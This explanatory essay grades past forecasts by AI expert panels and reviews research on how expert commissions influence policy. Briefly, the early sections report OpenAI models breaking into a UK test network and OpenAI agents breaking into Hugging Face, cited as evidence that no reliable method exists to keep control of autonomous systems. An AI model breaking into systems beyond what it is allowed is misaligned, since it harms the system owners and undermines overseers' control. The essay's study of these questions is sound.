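The table below also covers the Safety Report and the UN Panel. The two Safety Report entries come from *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) and the second full edition, Bengio (2026). "Overtaken" means a statement was reasonable when the experts made it but is no longer true.

AI capabilities changed fastest in mathematics and cybersecurity in 2026. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI announced the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network. The models succeeded without help in every completed run,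 but nobody was defending the network and a setup error had given them extra access at the start.

| Source | Statement | By December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI100, 2016 | "Autonomous transportation will soon be commonplace" | Driverless taxis operate in some cities, but people still drive most cars | Wrong |
| AI100, 2016 | AI is not "an imminent threat to humankind" | No such catastrophe in ten years | Right, as worded |
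| AI100, 2016 | AI systems are specialised, and each application takes "years of focused research" | People use a single general-purpose model for writing, programming and research | Overtaken |
| AI100, 2021 | Making independent mathematical discoveries remains an open challenge | OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture | Overtaken |
| AI100, 2021 | AI will likely remain very far from human abilities without closer coupling to the physical world | AI is transforming mathematics and software development with little such coupling | Wrong for intellectual work |
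| Safety Report, May 2024 | There is no substantial evidence yet that general-purpose AI can automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks | OpenAI's models broke into the UK institute's hardest test network | Overtaken |
| Safety Report, February 2026 | A slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration are all plausible by 2030 | Progress has been fast, but almost any outcome would fit | Too vague to judge |
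| UN Panel, July 2026 | There is no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer, and nobody has announced such a method | Right so far |

AI100's two panels erred in opposite directions, depending on the subject. The first was too hopeful about vehicles and robots. In *Transportation (Annotated)*, Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016) thought a typical North American city in 2030 was likely to have flying vehicles and personal robots. With four years left, that looks doubtful. The 2021 panel conceded that the predicted rapid progress in fully autonomous driving had "failed to materialize". Elsewhere in its report, the 2016 panel more cautiously predicted that cost and technical limits would restrict home robots to narrow tasks for the foreseeable future, and that prediction has held up better.

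Both panels expected too little of AI in software. The difference from self-driving cars is likely because a car has to drive correctly nearly every time before anyone can let it drive alone, while a program that writes code is useful even if a person must correct some of it. Better language models could therefore spread quickly despite their mistakes. The panels may also have found it harder to imagine one method working across so many tasks, because no earlier method had.

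An outdated assessment is a smaller failing than a wrong one, but it can do as much damage. The 2024 statement on cybersecurity described the evidence of its day, and a minister who relied on it in late 2026 would have been badly misled. Until April 2026 no model had beaten even the UK institute's small, weakly defended test network, so a report that was accurate in March would have been out of date well before the end of the year. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI accepts that in such a fast-moving field "any snapshot requires a commitment to revision". It can publish a brief when something changes, whereas AI100 waits five years between reports.

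Some important forecasts are hard to grade. The 2016 panel expected AI to replace tasks more than whole jobs in the near term, and the studies the UN Panel compared ten years later still have conflicting results.

Eight statements are also far too few to give a success rate for any of these bodies. Anyone choosing them in December 2026 already knows the outcomes, and striking failures are easier to find than dull successes. A table of the dangers the 2021 panel listed would make the same experts look far-sighted. Warnings are hard to judge too, because people may act on them. When a good safety record follows, as it did after the Asilomar rules of 1975, that record can't show whether the warning was exaggerated or helped prevent harm.

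### Why do panels expect too little?

Slow drafting explains some of the stale facts. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, the best systems could complete software and research tasks of about 40 minutes with a 50% success rate in January 2025, and tasks of more than two hours by August. At the doubling rate that the UN Panel cites, two hours would have grown to between 10 and 32 hours by December 2026, so a figure 16 months old could be too low by a factor of 5 to 16.

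But slow drafting is a poor explanation for the 2021 panel's forecasts. The committee set the panel's task in 2019, but the members started work in autumn 2020, a few months after OpenAI published GPT-3, the large language model that led to ChatGPT. Their report came out in September 2021. They could see the technology that would matter most, but they misjudged what a much bigger version of it would do. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), the announcement of a talk by Wooldridge, also asks why the field's insiders underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go.

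Bengio admitted in the interim Safety Report that the short time available had left "many important issues unaddressed or only covered briefly".

Relying on published research adds to the delay and also affects how panels describe what AI can do. "No substantial evidence yet" is accurate if nobody has found any, but a busy official may read it as "AI can't do this". That reading could be wrong if few people have looked, or if they looked only at old models. Panels could prevent much of this confusion by stating which models researchers tested and how hard they tried.

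The wish for agreement probably matters more for forecasts. Grosz and Stone write that the 2016 panel deliberately gave little weight to views it considered excessively optimistic or pessimistic, because it wanted a "balanced and sober assessment". This is sensible if the truth lies in the middle, but the members had to use their own expectations to decide which views were excessive. Anyone who had predicted in 2016 that a single program would be writing essays, passing law exams and proving theorems within ten years would presumably have seemed too optimistic. The 2021 panel thanked Stone for his "clever solutions to the not-uncommon differences of opinion" among its members. Readers might have learned more about the uncertainty if the report had presented those differences instead of resolving them.

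Experts may also hold back for fear of seeming alarmist. The best evidence for this comes from climate science. In *Climate Change Prediction*, published in 2013, Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues compared earlier predictions with later observations and examined how scientists had made those predictions. They found that IPCC assessments had underestimated important effects of warming more often than they had overestimated them, although critics often accused climate scientists of exaggerating. They called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They argued that scientists value restraint, scepticism and moderation, and so require stronger proof before they endorse a dramatic result.

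The IPCC's treatment of sea level shows how this can happen without dishonesty. Its 2007 report projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out any future rapid changes in the flow of the great ice sheets, because scientists could not yet model them well enough to agree on a number. The IPCC stated this openly, but the missing part was one of the most dangerous, and a reader who remembered only the range would have thought 59 centimetres was close to the worst case.

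AI100's first panel had a similar motive for restraint. Its members wanted to replace ideas from science fiction with realistic ones, and they feared that misunderstandings would turn people against useful technology. The 2009 panel had been just as keen to reassure the public. But no published draft or interview shows a member of either panel toning down a private fear, so the parallel with climate science remains a plausible guess.

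A simpler explanation is that nearly everyone underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, based on a survey from late 2025, found that AI models' benchmark results had outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. These forecasters gave individual estimates and didn't have to negotiate a joint text or present one to a minister. Consensus and caution may make a panel's underestimates worse, but they can't fully explain them.

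### Can panels also overstate the risks?

The opposite worry is that governments fill panels with people who are already alarmed. The Safety Report is open to this suspicion because its subject is risk and its chair has warned about loss of control for years. People who think a danger is trivial seldom make a career of studying it, so specialists will tend to take it seriously whether or not they should, and their agreement is weaker evidence of the danger than it appears.

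The table contains no clear case of an overstated danger. This is weaker evidence of the experts' accuracy than it may seem, because warnings in these reports rarely include a date or a probability. For example, a warning that AI "could" help someone build a weapon can't be disproved, however long passes without anyone doing so.

The same 2007 IPCC assessment that left out the ice sheets' faster flow also claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which was far too soon. The claim came from sources that had not been peer reviewed, and the IPCC expressed regret for it in 2010. The Safety Report may also cite unreviewed research, so it runs the same risk. A similar exaggeration would give opponents an easy way to dismiss the rest of the report.

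Choosing members for their expertise in AI can bias a panel towards reassurance. The 2016 panel consisted largely of people at the heart of AI's development, as Grosz and Stone put it, and few people like to say that their life's work may be dangerous. This makes AI100's change of tone since then more informative. Its panels have no special mandate to look for risks, yet the members of Wooldridge's panel concluded that dangers they would once have called science fiction were emerging. Their conclusion deserves more weight than the agreement between the Safety Report and the UN Panel, which share a leader.

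Panels could make both kinds of error easier to catch by giving numbers. In a 2019 study, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 old climate projections against the temperatures that followed and found that 10 had matched. They could do this because the projections were in degrees. An AI panel could ask each member to estimate, for example, the chance that a publicly available model will break into a named, actively defended test network by the end of 2028. Publishing the individual estimates would also show how far the members disagreed. AI100 is well placed to start, since its next panel is due to answer the same 12 questions in 2031 and could begin by marking the last panel's answers.

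## What do systematic studies say about the influence of expert bodies?

Political scientists have compared dozens of American commissions and well over a thousand Norwegian ones to find out whose advice gets used. They found that commissions achieve more than their reputation suggests, especially after a crisis, although most of the measures are better at showing whether advice was taken up than whether it had any influence. There seems to be no comparable study of expert bodies on AI. The closest study looks at public comments on American AI policy and covers the evidence people send to regulators, but not what regulators do with it.

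### Four ways to look for influence

Christensen's *Studying expert influence* (2022) defines influence as experts' ability to shape a policy decision in line with preferences based on their knowledge. Researchers look for it in four main ways.

The easiest way to measure influence is to count citations. Overton, a searchable index of policy documents launched in 2019, makes this possible on a large scale. *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?* (2022) found that about 493,000 policy documents in the index cited scientific papers more than 8.5 million times. Those documents cited only about 5% of the papers with a standard identifier in Scopus, a large research database. A citation therefore sets a paper apart, but it may not come from anyone in power. Overton includes documents written for policymakers as well as by them, so *Evidence for studying interactions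 between science and policy* (2026) describes citations as a sign of attention from policymakers "or at least from authors of policy documents". The count also doesn't show why officials cite a report. It may have persuaded them, they may want to look well informed, or they may be explaining why they rejected it.

Another method, text matching, uses software similar to a plagiarism checker to search laws and white papers for strings of words from expert reports. If several groups gave similar advice, this can show whose wording the drafters used, as with the OECD's definition of AI in the EU's AI Act. But the shared passage may be inconsequential background, and the method can't detect when an expert persuades a minister over the phone.

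Researchers can also reconstruct a decision from interviews and documents, which political scientists call process-tracing. They establish what the experts and their rivals wanted at the start, whether the experts could reach the decision-makers, what they argued, how the decision-makers responded, and how much of the advice ended up in the decision. This is the only one of the four methods that can show how advice caused a decision. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, for example, links the IPCC's reports to the Kyoto and Paris climate agreements, but only a reconstruction of the negotiations could show what governments would have agreed without them. The work is so slow that most studies cover only a handful of cases. Surveys reach more people, and one asked over 2,000 Australian officials how much they used research. But officials may exaggerate, since few like to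 admit that they ignore evidence, and only a few people know first-hand who influenced a particular decision.

Finally, researchers can score many commissions, for example by the share of their advice that the government adopted, and check which features go with high scores. This reveals patterns that no single case can. Its weakness is that governments choose each commission's subject, members and timing, and any of these could explain both the commission's features and its success.

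### What evidence do Americans send to AI regulators?

When an American federal agency proposes a rule, it generally has to invite and consider public comments. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from 10 agencies. They included only cases in which the agency later responded, for example with guidance or a report. They started with 13,698 comments and dropped 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. They also removed near-copies from mass campaigns and unreadable files, which left 2,664 comments.

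A language model then extracted the citations. In a test on documents the researchers had labelled by hand, it found between 81% and 90% of each type. The researchers sorted the cited sources into four classes, mostly by fixed rules such as whether a web address ended in ".gov", and used a second model and manual checks for difficult cases.

| Type of evidence | Citations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Websites, including news, company pages and social media | 14,403 | 54% |
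| Research articles | 5,364 | 20% |
| Government documents | 5,095 | 19% |
| Laws, regulations and court cases | 1,678 | 6% |

Companies cited less than every other group except individuals. In comments of equal length, universities gave 2.4 times as many citations as companies, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. The gap was widest for scientific work, which universities cited about eight times as often as companies did. Trade associations cited research about as rarely as companies, but they cited legal sources more than three times as often, so firms may be leaving legal arguments to the associations that represent them.

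About 42% of the citations to research were to preprints, papers that had not passed peer review when they were cited. Of the 921 different preprints, 44% have since appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. There was no significant difference here between types of commenter after accounting for the habits of individual organisations.

More than half of the commenters in the self-citation analysis cited their own work at least once, but just 38 of the 779 produced 55% of all self-citations. These 38 included civil society groups, companies, universities and trade associations. Of the research that universities cited, 40% was their own, compared with 16% for companies. This contradicts Tran and colleagues' statement in their discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often. Of the companies' own papers, 64% were preprints, compared with 39% for universities.

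The researchers conclude that comments alone give little support to the fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. This is a fair reading of the citations. The researchers also call civil society groups "honest brokers", a term for experts who widen the range of options, because these groups cited every type of evidence. That label goes too far, since a campaigner can cite 50 varied sources in support of a single policy, and the researchers did not record which policies the comments favoured.

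They could not measure whether this evidence changed any rules, because many of the proposals have not yet led to one. They review two earlier findings that suggest caution. Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. If the same is true of AI rules, the organisations that cite the least evidence may get the most of what they want. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came without any change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they later rejected, in his view to build a record that would hold up in court.

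### Do policymakers cite the AI reports?

The study of public comments has no separate category for reports by expert bodies. Its sorting rules would probably class NSCAI's final report as a government document, an AI100 report on Stanford's site as a website, and the Safety Report as a research article if the commenter cited the preprint. Such reports may well be among the 26,540 citations, but the published totals can't show how many. Searching the extracted references for a dozen titles would show how often those reports were cited.

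There also seems to be no published count of how often ministries or parliaments cite these reports. The closest figure is for preprints. According to Tran and colleagues, Simon Suh and Daniene Byrne found that preprints rose from 5% of citations in AI policy documents in 2015 to 40% in 2024. Officials who write about AI evidently use recent research, but they may get it directly from the papers rather than from a panel's summary.

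Overton could supply the missing count because it also records citations between policy documents. A researcher would need to separate laws, white papers and parliamentary records from other documents, because expert reports are also written for policymakers and the UN Panel's references to the Safety Report would presumably count as policy citations. Two panels that cite each other could then look influential even if no minister had read their reports.

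### Fifty-one American commissions

Outside AI, the most thorough study of whether commissions matter is Tama's *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011). It tests the common belief that American leaders appoint commissions only to avoid responsibility. *ISSF Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), a set of reviews with a reply from Tama, describes his methods. He studied 51 national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006, and measured success partly by whether the government adopted a commission's main recommendations, wholly or partly, within two years. He also interviewed 209 commissioners, staff and officials, who rated a commission's effect on policy from 1 (none) to 5 (very large).

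The median rating was 2.95. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 scored highest, with 4.61, and one on women in the armed forces lowest, with 1.33. Several conditions went with success:

- A crisis had put pressure on politicians to act.
- The mandate was narrow.
- The president or a department had created the commission. Such commissions started faster than those Congress created, and their members disagreed less.
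- The members were unanimous.
- They had political standing, which mattered more than technical expertise.
- They lobbied for their recommendations after publishing them.

ThreatBeat's *Learning from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission* reports that, in Tama's data, commissions that the executive branch created in response to a crisis had on average about half of their recommendations carried out. These are only tendencies. The 9/11 Commission ranked first even though Congress created it and gave it a broad mandate, helped by the crisis, its unanimity and a long publicity campaign. NSCAI also had a broad mandate from Congress, and it had no crisis behind it, but it worked hard to get its proposals into law.

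The ratings are the weaker of Tama's two measures. Each is based on two to twenty interviews, with a median of six, and some interviewees were judging their own work. Loch Johnson, one of the reviewers, points out that a 2000 commission on terrorism scored 3.08 although the government adopted none of its main recommendations over the next year and a half. A commission on intelligence scored only 2.78, although Johnson credits it with many quiet improvements inside the agencies. He worked for that commission, so he may be generous to it, but the terrorism commission's score is still hard to explain.

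Adopting a recommendation is also easier than making it work. Amy Zegart studied 12 commissions and task forces on intelligence and counterterrorism from 1991 to 2001 and found that the government had done little about their advice. Tama replies that she counted only recommendations that were implemented, whereas he counted those that were adopted, and that the commissions she studied worked in a decade without a major crisis. The two studies therefore conflict less than they first appear to.

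A deeper problem with the finding about crises is that governments tend to act after a disaster with or without a commission, so some of the reforms Tama counts would probably have happened anyway. His case studies help to separate a commission's influence from the effect of the disaster itself. For example, the idea of a single director of national intelligence dates back at least to 1971, but it gained political momentum only after the 9/11 Commission endorsed it. Tama accepts that most recommendations are not original, but he thinks the backing of a unanimous group from both parties makes an existing idea respectable enough to pass.

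### Norway's paper trail

Norway suits this kind of research because its governments follow a standard procedure, and researchers can compare the documents from each stage. According to SGI's *Consensus Building*, the government circulates a committee's report for comment, normally for three months, and then presents a bill or a white paper to parliament.

Christensen and Hesstvedt, in *The influence of advisory commissions on policy debates*, counted citations to the reports of nearly 1,600 Norwegian commissions from 1972 to 2017. Commissions with more academics had a greater impact on policy debates. Tama found political standing more important than expertise, but the findings don't necessarily conflict because the two studies measure different things. A report can be quoted in debates for years without a government adopting its main proposal.

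The Norwegian result may also reflect how officials choose what to cite. Christensen argues that a few misleading citations matter less when the counts are large. That holds if such citations are spread evenly, but a ministry that wants its policy to look scientific has a reason to cite professors. Commissions full of academics would then be cited more without having more effect on decisions. The finding is therefore good evidence of how much attention commissions receive, but weaker evidence of their influence on policy.

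Other researchers question how independent the members are. Forum and Hesstvedt (2025), in *Party Representation on Government Advisory Commissions*, matched more than 15,000 commission members with lists of candidates in Norwegian elections and found the commissions more partisan than researchers had assumed. If members of a governing party sit on a commission, that may explain why the government likes its advice. AI has become politically sensitive in several countries, and Hesstvedt and Christensen, who studied government control of more than 400 commissions, expected politicians to exert more control on such subjects.

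We learn less about influence from comparing only the membership of commissions. Policy & Politics' *Experts in governance* (2025) summarises a study of how the role of academics on commissions has changed in Norway, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. The study shows whom governments invite, but ministers can ignore a commission's advice even when many of its members are academics.

### Delay, justification or influence?

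Governments do appoint experts to put off a decision or to defend one they have already made, and sceptics say they do so often. Such motives don't settle whether the experts have influence, a point that *The influence of experts on public policy*, a University of Oslo research plan, makes about symbolic appointments in general. In 2004, after searches in Iraq had failed to find weapons of mass destruction, President George W. Bush appointed a commission on American intelligence about such weapons. Tama's *Terrorism and National Security Reform* says he wanted mainly to defuse the political pressure in an election year, but it also credits the commission with helping to bring about major intelligence reforms.

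A commission can also change the outcome when an official uses it to justify a view he already holds. In 1983 the US defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, sponsored a commission on the bombing of a Marine barracks in Beirut, partly to promote reforms he already favoured. He also opposed keeping American troops in Lebanon, and former officials told Tama that the report strengthened his position and hastened the troops' withdrawal. The commission helped Weinberger win the argument with his colleagues, so it had influence without needing to change his mind.

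Telling these cases apart requires evidence from before the experts started work as well as after they finished:

| Evidence | Delay | Justification | Influence on the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's plans before the appointment | None, or a wish to avoid the subject | Already match the later advice | Undecided, or different from the later advice |
| Response to unwelcome advice | Ignores it | Ignores it | Accepts some of it |
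| After the report | Silence or another review | Quickly adopts what it had planned | Changes a draft, budget or deadline |

Acceptance of unwelcome advice is especially good evidence of expert influence, because a government that only wanted support for its plans has no reason to accept such advice. In *The Political Dynamics of Expert Group Influence*, Christensen and Hesstvedt use a related test on a larger scale, comparing how often left-wing and right-wing governments cite reports from commissions that the other side appointed. If only the side that appointed a commission uses its report, the report probably served to justify what that side already wanted.

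A commission's influence is harder to judge when the government does not respond, because its proposals may be taken up later. The Hart-Rudman Commission proposed a homeland security agency in early 2001, and President Bush and Vice President Cheney declined to be briefed on its recommendations. A researcher who checked that August would have recorded a failure, but Senator Joseph Lieberman took up the idea after the September attacks, and the United States later created the Department of Homeland Security.

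Suppose a commission recommends that an independent laboratory test every medical chatbot before hospitals may use it. A year later the government introduces a bill that requires this, cites the report nine times and copies one of its sentences. The health minister tells an interviewer that the commission was decisive. Citation counts, text matching and the interview all suggest that the commission influenced the bill.

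Then the ministry releases its files. If a memo from before the commission's appointment already contains the same requirement, and parliament was ready to pass it, the experts only supplied the justification. But the files might instead show that the ministry had planned to let developers test their own chatbots, and that officials changed the draft after the commission showed them dangerous errors that developers' tests had missed. That would be strong evidence of influence, and even stronger if a neighbouring country with a similar draft and no commission had kept self-testing. Even if the ministry had always wanted independent tests, the commission could have mattered if its unanimous report won over the opposition and created a majority for them.
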